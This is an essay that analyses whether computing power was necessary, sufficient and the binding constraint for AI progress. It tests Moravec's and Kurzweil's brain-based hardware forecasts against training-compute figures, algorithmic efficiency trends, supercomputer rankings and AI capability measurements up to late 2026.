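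The times are too optimistic, for several reasons. LeCun's training run took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP, counted the same way, so over three days the Sun performed some 250,000 FLOP a second. The Sun ran at about 10 MIPS, so it used about 40 instructions for every useful FLOP. Slow software and a training algorithm that did extra work caused some of that inefficiency. EXO Labs' Pentium II did better, performing one FLOP every 11 to 17 clock cycles, based on the 350 MHz speed given in Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. If the 1998 supercomputer had been as inefficient as the Sun, it would have taken eleven weeks to train AlexNet.

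The supercomputer would probably have been suited to training AlexNet, since physicists had such machines built for this kind of arithmetic. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards, whose combined top speed of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s matched the supercomputer's nominal speed, rather than the two days that speed implies. Deep Blue would have been useless for training AlexNet, because its 3 million MIPS came from chips that could only process chess moves. Its general-purpose part ran at 1,000 MIPS, and training AlexNet at that speed would take 16 years.

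The table also leaves out memory. Moravec noticed that computers have historically had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes, so they would not fit on a typical 1 MIPS machine. The training algorithm keeps several numbers for each weight, so training GPT-3 takes nearly 3 trillion bytes, about three times what the largest machines of 1998 held. Engineers can keep the overflow on disks, but this slows the computation. The data was missing too, since in 1998 nobody had collected a million labelled photographs and the web held far too little text to train GPT-3.

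### The falling cost of a fixed ability

A calculation like this goes out of date as methods improve. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, for about $43,000. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) on 31 January, Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after 3.04 hours of training on a computer with eight H100 graphics processors, which cost about $73 to rent for that time. He estimated that the cost had fallen by a factor of 2.5 every year. By 4 March he and another contributor had cut the time to 2.02 hours and the cost to $48. Later that month, AI agents that Karpathy had assigned to the problem cut the time to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026).

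Much of this saving comes from cheaper chips, which don't affect how much compute is necessary. If GPT-2 learned from 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, its training took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. Training nanochat took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 23 times less. The remaining factor of 26 in the January figure comes from hardware that costs less per operation and software that uses it more efficiently.

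Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* separates the two more carefully, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Gundlach estimated that the FLOP needed to reach that standard have fallen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2019, or about 2.2 a year including the gains from better data and better use of it. An earlier study of published models by Ho and colleagues put the rate at 2.8. Gundlach and colleagues had also found that some of the most important improvements save proportionally more computation in larger models, so the speedrun may understate progress at the leading edge.

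To train GPT-3 in one year, the 1998 supercomputer would need methods about 3,000 times more efficient than those of 2020. Researchers would reach that point in 2037 if efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, or in 2030 if it improved 2.2-fold. The training compute necessary for a given ability therefore depends on the year, and it has fallen in every measurement so far.

The speedrun record of October 2026 illustrates how hard it is to hold an ability fixed. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. It had been 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024. Eight H100s can perform at most about 10^17 operations in 6.7 seconds, which the 1998 supercomputer could have done in ten hours. But the contest only requires predicting the next token as well as the smallest version of GPT-2, a much easier target than Karpathy's.

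Brunborg's model gets hints from a lookup table that records which token usually follows each short sequence. The computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build the table from 37 billion tokens of text while the graphics processors train the model. The model receives the most common continuations and learns how much weight to give them. Everyday phrases account for most of the total gain, but scores improve most on passages that occur only a few times in the text, such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*. On these, a model without hints scores between 3.4 and 4.6, where 0 is perfect prediction, and Brunborg's scores between 0.03 and 0.19.

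Looking up quotations is a legitimate and clever way to predict text, but it replaces computation with memory. A model that does this may lack other abilities that usually go with the same score. The compute needed to reach a given score on one test can therefore fall much faster than the compute needed for the abilities the test was meant to measure.

### The hindsight problem

All these experiments rely on methods that people developed using much faster computers. Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have tested each proposed change over thousands of games on computers lent by volunteers, because most improvements are tiny. A gain of five Elo points raises a program's expected score against its previous version from 50% to 50.7%, and detecting that takes more than 10,000 games. At four hours a game, testing one change on a single 486 would take more than four years. Even at a minute a game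 it would take a week, and the developers have tested many thousands of changes. A programmer in 1994 might have had the same ideas but could not have found out which of them worked.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how much compute one such search used. Over two weeks, AI agents looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours of processor time, and cut the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% reduction saves under two minutes on an average run, so the improved recipe would have to be run about half a million times to save as much compute as the search used. A single run of that recipe takes less than an hour and a half, which gives no indication of the compute needed to find it.

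Many of the speedrun's methods also came from outside the contest. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contestants made training 31 times faster. Ideas they took directly from published papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted for 3.0, and ideas they invented for 1.6. Some of the published ideas came from researchers with far larger computers.

Discovery doesn't always take that much compute, though. One of the contestants' inventions, a training algorithm called Muon, was later used to train Chinese large language models, so a method discovered on a small scale can work on a large one. But "small" here means eight H100s, which together are over 2,000 times as fast as the 1998 supercomputer. LeCun's network is a better example, because his team developed it on a workstation and Karpathy was struck by how modern its design looked.

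Even so, speed affects how much a researcher can learn from such a network. A hundred experiments with it would have taken the Sun ten months, but take a laptop two and a half hours. LeCun's team also had no way to find out that the design would still work with a million times as many weights, which turned out to be its most important property.

If a modern method works on an old machine, faster hardware was not necessary to run the program, and if the old machine can also train it, faster hardware was not necessary for training either. This does not show how much compute people needed to discover the method. No experiment can test that directly, because the experimenters already know which ideas succeed.

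### Is there a lower limit?

Proving that compute was necessary for every possible program would require finding a minimum. A correct estimate of the brain's computing power would only set an upper limit on that minimum, because brains achieve human-level intelligence with whatever computing power they have. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, for instance, is a speed that would probably be enough. Likewise, Deep Blue beat Kasparov with 3 million MIPS, but the true requirement turned out to be 68 MIPS or less.

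The same applies to the argument from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This limits how much computing a brain can do, at least by ordinary means, but a program might need far less.

Childhood suggests a similar upper limit on the computation needed for training. Twenty years is about 6 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by adulthood. That is about twice GPT-3's training compute and less than a hundredth of what the largest runs of 2025 used. If the brain estimate is right, learning to think like an adult takes far less than 10^26 FLOP. However, a child starts with a brain that evolution designed, and the figure doesn't include what went into that design.

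Chess provides the closest thing to experimental evidence that a minimum amount of computing power was necessary. Halving the number of positions that the program Houdini 3 can examine lowers its rating by 79 Elo points when it starts from 4 million positions a move, but by 303 points when it starts from 4,000. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage over older programs also shrinks on very slow machines, and suspected that better algorithms would never reduce the computing power needed by much more than a factor of a thousand. That is a reasonable guess, but these results come from particular programs, which their developers tuned for fast computers. Someone who set out to write the best possible program for a 1985 machine might do much better.

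Mathematicians can prove minimum computing requirements for some problems. They have shown, for example, that the time needed for perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. That result doesn't set a minimum for the ordinary board of 64 squares, where a program with a complete table of positions could look up the best move. A lookup table also rules out any minimum on speed alone for human-level intelligence, since a computer with unlimited memory could store an answer to every question in advance. The table would need about 10^470 entries just to cover every message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A minimum would therefore have to combine speed with memory, and it would need an exact definition of human-level intelligence, which nobody has.

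The remaining argument, Moravec's argument from the senses, does establish a minimum amount of computing power, but it is only a few MIPS. His threshold is tens of millions of times higher.

### Which versions survive

It is unproven, and looks doubtful, that every possible human-level program needs as much computing power as Moravec or Kurzweil predicted. Kurzweil's threshold is easier to reject than Moravec's. Suppose a language model uses 100 billion weights to produce each token. At 20 tokens a second, several times faster than speech, it needs 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 5,000 times less than Kurzweil's figure. If a model of that size counts as human-level, his threshold was far above the minimum. The same model would need a twenty-fifth of Moravec's 10^14, which is not a dramatic gap given the uncertainty in converting his units. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before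 it answers might also have to run faster to keep up with a person. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Moravec's number may turn out to be roughly what people needed with the methods they found, even though his argument for it was weak.

The claim that computing power was necessary holds up much better for training. With the methods people actually discovered, a 1 MIPS computer was many thousands of times too slow to train even AlexNet, and no computer of the 1990s could have trained GPT-3. Better methods keep lowering the requirement, but by factors of tens or hundreds over several years, while the gap between the AI laboratory's computer of the 1970s and what training GPT-3 required is a factor of billions. Both forecasters' thresholds are speeds for running a mind, so they don't capture the requirement for training.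 A $1,000 machine at Moravec's threshold would need a century to train GPT-3. Engineers have used far more training compute than his forecast would suggest, so if he was wrong about how much power AI developers would need, his estimate was too low.

The claim about discovery is the hardest to test and probably the most important. The old-hardware experiments don't test it, but the amount of compute used in the searches behind Stockfish and the speedrun suggests that finding an efficient method can take thousands of times more compute than using it. However, LeCun's work on a workstation shows that some of the central ideas took very little compute to find. Slow computers mainly made it harder for their users to learn which of their ideas were worth pursuing.

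## Was computing power sufficient once it was available?

One can test the sufficiency claim by finding when a computer first passed each hardware threshold, what AI could do then, and how many years later AI reached human level. If sufficiency is immediate, AI should reach human level as soon as the threshold is passed, and if it is delayed, within the time the forecaster allowed.

The dates depend on the price of the machine and on numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits, but neural networks work well with 16 and often with 8 or fewer. Most chips are much faster at lower precision, and a graphics card can be over 200 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. Brain signals are noisy, so low precision seems fairer for comparing computers with brains, but the supercomputer rankings use 64 bits.

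### The supercomputers of 2005 and 2013

TOP500's *June 2005* (2005), an edition of a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, put IBM's BlueGene/L first, at 136.8 trillion operations per second, above Moravec's threshold of 100 trillion (10^14). Machines are ranked by how fast they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. In 1998 Moravec had expected the largest machines to be more than powerful enough "a decade hence", so BlueGene/L passed his threshold about three years early.

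Computers reached Moravec's older threshold of 10^13 even sooner. In 1988 he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach it before 2010. By his own account, Virginia Tech did so in 2004 by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* dates this milestone to 2008, but the ten fastest machines in June 2005 had all passed it already.

Kurzweil's supercomputer forecast was slightly too optimistic. In 2001 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to perform 10^15 calculations per second by 2005 and supercomputers to match the brain, at 2 × 10^16, by 2010. According to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), BlueGene/L had reached 2.8 × 10^14, just over a quarter of the speed he expected. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 passed the brain threshold in TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), with a measured speed of 3.4 × 10^16. Two American machines, Titan and Sequoia, had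 theoretical top speeds above the threshold in 2012, but their measured speeds were below it.

### What $1,000 buys

The table uses Nvidia's launch prices and listed top speeds for three graphics cards. The last column applies the formula that Kurzweil published in 2001.

| Year | Card | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | Kurzweil's curve for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | RTX 3080, $699 | 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
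| 2023 | RTX 4070 Ti, $799 | 6 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| 2026 | RTX 5080, $999 | 9 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^13 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 |

The 2026 row uses a card launched in January 2025. Its retail price may have changed since, and it also needs a computer to run in, but neither affects the result much. At 16 bits, about $1,000 bought Moravec's 10^14 in 2020, at the start of the decade he named. At 32 bits, $1,000 still doesn't quite buy that much. However, Grace converted instructions into FLOP with an empirical formula that lowers Moravec's threshold to 3 × 10^13, which the 2020 card reaches even at 32 bits.

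The RTX 5080 does not reach Kurzweil's threshold at any precision. Even at 4 bits, its listed speed is 22 times too low. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) checked Kurzweil's forecast against the price data in his own 2024 book and found that $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of 10^16. That is about 10^14, which is enough to meet Moravec's price forecast but not Kurzweil's.

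The shortfall is also growing, from a factor of about 10 in 2020 to nearly 500 in 2026. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 1.7 to 2.46 years, the range Epoch AI measured, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second at 16 bits between 2036 and 2041. Kurzweil expected hardware at that price to come before human-level AI, which he predicted by 2029. On present trends, the hardware will arrive at least seven years after that deadline.

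### Immediate sufficiency fails

| Threshold and machine | Forecast | Passed | Years since, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, a $10 million supercomputer (Moravec) | before 2010 | 2004 | 22 |
| 10^14, the largest supercomputer (Moravec) | about 2008 | 2005 | 21 |
| 2 × 10^16, the largest supercomputer (Kurzweil) | 2010 | 2013 | 13 |
| 10^14, a $1,000 computer (Moravec) | 2020s | 2020, at 16 bits | 6 |
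| 2 × 10^16, a $1,000 computer (Kurzweil) | 2019 to 2025 | not yet | none |

In November 2005, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* described BlueGene/L as nearly three times as fast as the average human brain, the ratio implied by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. That autumn a robot car finished a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, but no program could hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph. By 2013 neural networks were becoming good at recognizing objects in photographs, but they still could not hold a sensible conversation.

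Immediate sufficiency means that existing methods would have worked on these machines, but in 2005 nobody had a human-level program waiting for a faster computer. This also answers the possible objection that nobody tried AI on them, and that BlueGene/L, according to its owner, LLNL, was used to maintain America's nuclear weapons without test explosions.

Hardware capable of training some later systems existed before their designs and some of their data did. At its measured speed, BlueGene/L could have done the arithmetic for training AlexNet, the image classifier of 2012, in half an hour. Tianhe-2 could have done the arithmetic for GPT-3 in about 100 days, seven years before OpenAI released it. Neither machine would have run at full speed on such work, but even at a tenth of that speed, AlexNet would have taken only five hours and GPT-3 less than three years.

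Grace pointed out in 2015 that if people were sure human-level hardware had arrived uneventfully, they could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important. It is hard to be sure, because the speed required depends on how much detail a brain simulation needs. Grace also listed estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for three increasing levels of detail, at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Anyone defending the claim that computing power is immediately sufficient can therefore choose a higher estimate. The leading supercomputer passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, again without producing a mind, but nobody had a detailed scan of a human brain to run on it.

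### Waiting for cheap machines

Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow once sufficient computing power became affordable, not as soon as the first supercomputer was fast enough. He set this condition in advance, writing in 1998 that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable." The test of his claim therefore starts in about 2020. Since he expected machines to rival people by about 2050, more than twenty years of that test remain.

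Moravec was mistaken to expect a wait for cheaper computers on the grounds that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person. A company can train a model on expensive hardware, then copy it and rent the copies to millions of customers. The factory supercomputers he described relied on such copying, but he didn't conclude that a supercomputer could pay for itself long before a $1,000 computer matched the brain.

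Rental prices also give an earlier date for affordable hardware, if affordable means cheaper than the person it replaces. By Grace's figures, hardware at Moravec's threshold cost about $3 an hour in 2015 and had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, eleven years before the $1,000 graphics card. Hardware at 10^16, the lower threshold in Kurzweil's 2005 book, would have become cheaper than that worker around 2019. Human-level AI didn't follow promptly after 2009 either.

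Kurzweil allowed ten years for the software to be developed once cheap hardware was available, but that hardware still hasn't arrived. If human-level AI comes by 2029, he will have been right about the date but wrong that the cheap hardware would come first.

### A speed and a total

Both thresholds are speeds for running a mind, whereas the AI of the 2020s needed a large total for training. Comparing a speed with a total requires a length of time. A person of thirty has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, that person's brain has performed

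10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 operations.

GPT-3's training in 2020 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the thirty-year total at Moravec's speed, and the largest runs of 2025 took about a thousand times that total. At Kurzweil's speed, the thirty-year total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Developers therefore matched thirty years of brain activity in 2020 by Moravec's figure and in 2023 by Kurzweil's, but neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 was human-level across most intellectual tasks. On this reading, reaching the thresholds was still not immediately sufficient, although the delay after reaching them is much shorter.

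Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil proposed this reading. Like the estimate for childhood, it leaves out evolution's contribution. People also learn from far less text than a language model does. The choice of thirty years is somewhat arbitrary, but using ten or sixty would change little on this scale.

To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, developers need about 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 times Moravec's threshold and 600 times Kurzweil's. Moravec's factory supercomputers, at 1,000 times the power of a robot's brain, would take about thirty years to do the same computation, which is longer than developers want to wait.

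This also undermines Shulman and Sandberg's test, which treats spare computing power at the arrival of human-level AI as a sign that software was the limit. Suppose again that the finished system has 100 billion weights and produces 20 tokens a second. The computers that trained it could run nearly three million copies. That spare capacity exists because training needed the machines, so it doesn't show that hardware had stopped being the limit.

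### Yudkowsky's case against brain comparisons

Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI arrives in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t)),

where C is the compute available, K is knowledge and R is the compute required given that knowledge. Moravec could plot C. He had no graph of K and no idea of the function R, so in effect he replaced the whole right-hand side with a constant, the brain's speed.

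Yudkowsky's sharpest argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find predictions based on computing power more persuasive only because they know less about how either kind of mind computes.

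He is confident that a program could match a person with less computation than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel. A fast processor can imitate a thousand parallel steps by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always match a fast one, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows at its temperature. That supports his view that evolution leaves plenty of room for improvement, although the brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than it needs.

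The imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue reasonably replies that evolution, without planning, turned a chimpanzee-like brain into a human one with roughly this much computing power. Engineers can plan, he argues, so they should need at most perhaps a hundred times as much. Yudkowsky answers that on this theory the supercomputers of 1988 should have matched the vision and agility of spiders. That is a fair challenge, but hardly anyone was using supercomputers to imitate spiders, so it has the same problem as the BlueGene/L example.

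A better defence treats the estimate of the brain's computing power as an upper limit on what is needed, which holds if people can find methods at least as good as evolution's. Yudkowsky's points about efficiency fit this well. But finding such methods is the whole software problem, so the limit gives no date without an estimate of when people will find them.

The energy argument has also weakened with experience. Developers have repeatedly made neural networks more capable by training them with more computation, and the gains have followed fairly regular curves. Supplying more power without more computation has no such effect. The measured link between computation and ability comes from experiments on neural networks, not from estimates of the brain.

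### The cost of rerunning evolution

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several guesses at the compute needed to train it with 2020 methods, most of them based on the brain, and weighted them by plausibility. She then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when enough compute would be available. *Biological Anchors* summarises her forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

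Her highest estimate was the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of evolution. She estimated that animals, most of them tiny nematode worms, together performed about 10^25 operations per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, that comes to a little over 10^41 operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the report, gives 10^45, but the original figure was 10^41.

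With that much compute, it is easy to defend the claim that computing power is sufficient. Developers could in principle let simulated creatures compete until some became intelligent, and they would need to understand very little about intelligence to do it. However, they would also have to simulate an environment, and evolution might not produce intelligence every time. The claim is still much safer than saying that 10^14 operations per second would be enough.

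The safer claim is of very little help in predicting when AI will arrive. The evolution total is 10^15 times the largest training runs of 2025, a gap of about 50 doublings. If budgets stayed fixed, cheaper chips would take 85 to 120 years to close it. Raising any threshold makes it more plausible that reaching it would be enough, but also more likely that somebody will succeed long before then.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute (the amount of compute combined with the efficiency of the algorithms using it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their figures for spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Cotra relied mostly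 on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed progress would be slower for harder tasks, but algorithms for leading-edge AI improved faster.

An error like this has a large effect on forecasts. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 22 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in 12. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

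This result partly supports both sides. Cotra was right that progress would be smooth enough to measure in units of compute, and neural networks have not yet been replaced by a radically new approach, which Yudkowsky thought likely if AI took until the 2050s. But he had warned that knowledge was the hard part to graph, and the forecast got that part wrong. He also noted that if algorithms always doubled in efficiency every two to three years, the methods of 2006 should have matched any AI of 2021 with about fifty times the compute. They almost certainly couldn't have, because older methods stop improving beyond a certain size, even with more compute.

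### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

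Even forecasters who follow these trends closely have underestimated them. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said her forecast already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks were that long.

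Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows the same acceleration. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year. The index has no point marked "human", so it measures the pace of progress but not how far AI still has to go.

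Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when work is judged as a whole and not only by an automatic test. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours.

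Whether this is human-level AI depends on the definition. Models meet the loosest version of the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that, after five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and a real person, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The rules Kurzweil agreed to for a 2002 bet are much stricter, with three judges who each interview every candidate for two hours. He has also said, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and no system is close to that.

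Moravec described human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. By late 2026 the flood has covered the foothills, much of programming and some social interaction, but nobody has built a robot with a person's all-round dexterity. If the goal is to match people across most intellectual tasks, AI is near it and has perhaps reached it for work with checkable answers, but not yet for work that depends on judgement.

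The remaining distance could close quickly. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. If it is about right, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks quite possible.

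### Right for the wrong reason

Even if human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil's explanation would still be wrong in an important respect, because the software did not come from reverse engineering the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted massively parallel computers running biologically inspired models, "which we will devise largely by understanding how the brain works". The computers are massively parallel, and the basic idea of neural networks came from biology, as did some early designs for vision. But engineers developed large language models mostly by trying things out on computers and keeping what improved the results. Brain scanning is still far from mapping a whole human brain. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. On Kurzweil's figure, a human brain has 700,000 times as many.

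The $1,000 computer played little part either. Performing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 50,000 of the graphics cards in the table, at a cost of $50 million, even if they ran at full speed throughout. Developers use more expensive chips that run well below full speed, so they pay much more. Both forecasters therefore underestimated the computing speed developers would need and the money they would spend by similarly large factors. These errors have opposite effects on the forecast date. If budgets had stayed at $1,000, computers would have been 50,000 times too slow for a training run of that size, delaying it by nearly 16 doublings, or 27 to 38 years. Moravec's allowance for factory supercomputers covers some of this gap, but Kurzweil's forecast has no comparable allowance.

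If human-level AI arrived by 2029, that would still be evidence for Kurzweil over a sceptic who had given that date little chance. But someone who expected it to come from large neural networks, enormous budgets and a great deal of text would also have predicted roughly this date, along with the slow progress in brain scanning and the absence of the $1,000 machine. Those last two details favour that theory over Kurzweil's.

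Moravec does better in the comparison because he expected progress through trial and error on faster machines and didn't depend on brain scans. Human-level AI around 2030 would be about twenty years ahead of his published date, and it would satisfy his delayed sufficiency claim if the methods that produced it needed the new compute. It would not show that 10^14 operations per second was the figure that mattered, because those systems would have used far more than that in training.

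## Was computing power the binding constraint before 2012?

In 1998 Moravec called computing power the pacing factor for AI. His main evidence was a history of the machines AI researchers had used. By his account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and programs for reading, speech and driving improved along with it. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if slow computers had been holding these programs back.

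### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | as much as a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
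| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | workstation or personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1998 | workstation or personal computer | a few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

Before 1990, researchers took almost all of the improvement in computing as lower prices, and the field used the savings to equip many more people. A laboratory that still had the million dollars it once spent on a PDP-10 could have bought a thousand 1 MIPS computers in 1990, or perhaps one machine hundreds of times faster. So the stall was partly a decision about how to spend money. Moravec blamed it mainly on budgets that shrank after the Vietnam War, but also on habit and a lingering belief that the early machines should have been fast enough.

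By 1990 the machines were so cheap that further improvement went into speed rather than lower prices. At about 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-designed letter features. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, running at about 115 MIPS, recognised continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. In 1996 the program EQP proved a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS the proof would have taken nearly five years.

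Chess provides a comparison group. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the stall, for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily while most of the field, in Moravec's view, made no progress. This is better evidence for the hardware thesis than the trend after 1990, because chess programmers had faster machines than their colleagues during the same period. But their problem was also unusually well suited to computers, because chess has a few exact rules and a program can play it well without knowing anything about the world.

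Moravec's timing is also less precise than the table suggests. He reported having a 20 MIPS workstation on his desk in 1992, but yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990 gives only 4 MIPS by then. He also wrote in the same paper that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s. The stall evidently ended a few years early for well-equipped groups.

### Typical machines or the largest?

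Hanson asked whether progress depended on the largest machine that any AI researcher could use or on the typical one. In the first case, Moravec needed figures for the largest machines, because flat computing power in typical machines would not explain the field's pace. In the second, the field could have sped up by giving a few people supercomputers, an idea Moravec later explored in his staffing model.

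Moravec answered that almost nobody in AI had a larger machine. Only a handful of supercomputers existed, and weapons laboratories and code-breakers had most of them. Even the big machines that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. But his own examples suggest the largest machines mattered. Sphinx II had nearly thirty times the power his doubling rule gives for a typical AI program of 1992, and dictation programs for ordinary personal computers went on sale only later.

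Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had kept pace with computer speed, but many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning the number of facts entered into the program. Progress in speed-limited fields is weak evidence about the others. Moravec replied that AI's founders had made a giant mistake in "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". That may be right, but he gave no figures showing that a knowledge-limited field had advanced faster when its computers did.

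*AI Progress, Massive Parallelism and Humility*, by Geller, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, provides some evidence for Hanson's side. It compares a 1963 collection of AI papers with the proceedings of a 1995 conference. The computers were clearly from different eras, since one 1963 program used 1,200 words of a machine's fast memory and a 1995 system ran on a workstation with 64 megabytes. The passages on understanding language were much harder to date. Geller concluded that core areas such as language and face recognition had not advanced as expected, several years into what Moravec called the thaw.

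Hanson's objection also helps Moravec's case. If researchers avoided vision and speech because their computers were too slow, a shortage of computing power had shaped what the field worked on. That would fit Hausmann's description of a binding constraint, under which the activities that survive are those that depend least on the scarce resource.

### The Connection Machine

Hanson had thought of one exception to the 1 MIPS rule. Hillis (1985), in *The Connection Machine*, described a computer made of many simple processors, perhaps a million, all working at once. He hoped such computers would help people build a machine that could think. His company, Thinking Machines, sold several versions, and a few AI laboratories received them. Those laboratories' experience is the nearest thing to an experiment in giving AI researchers of the time more computing power.

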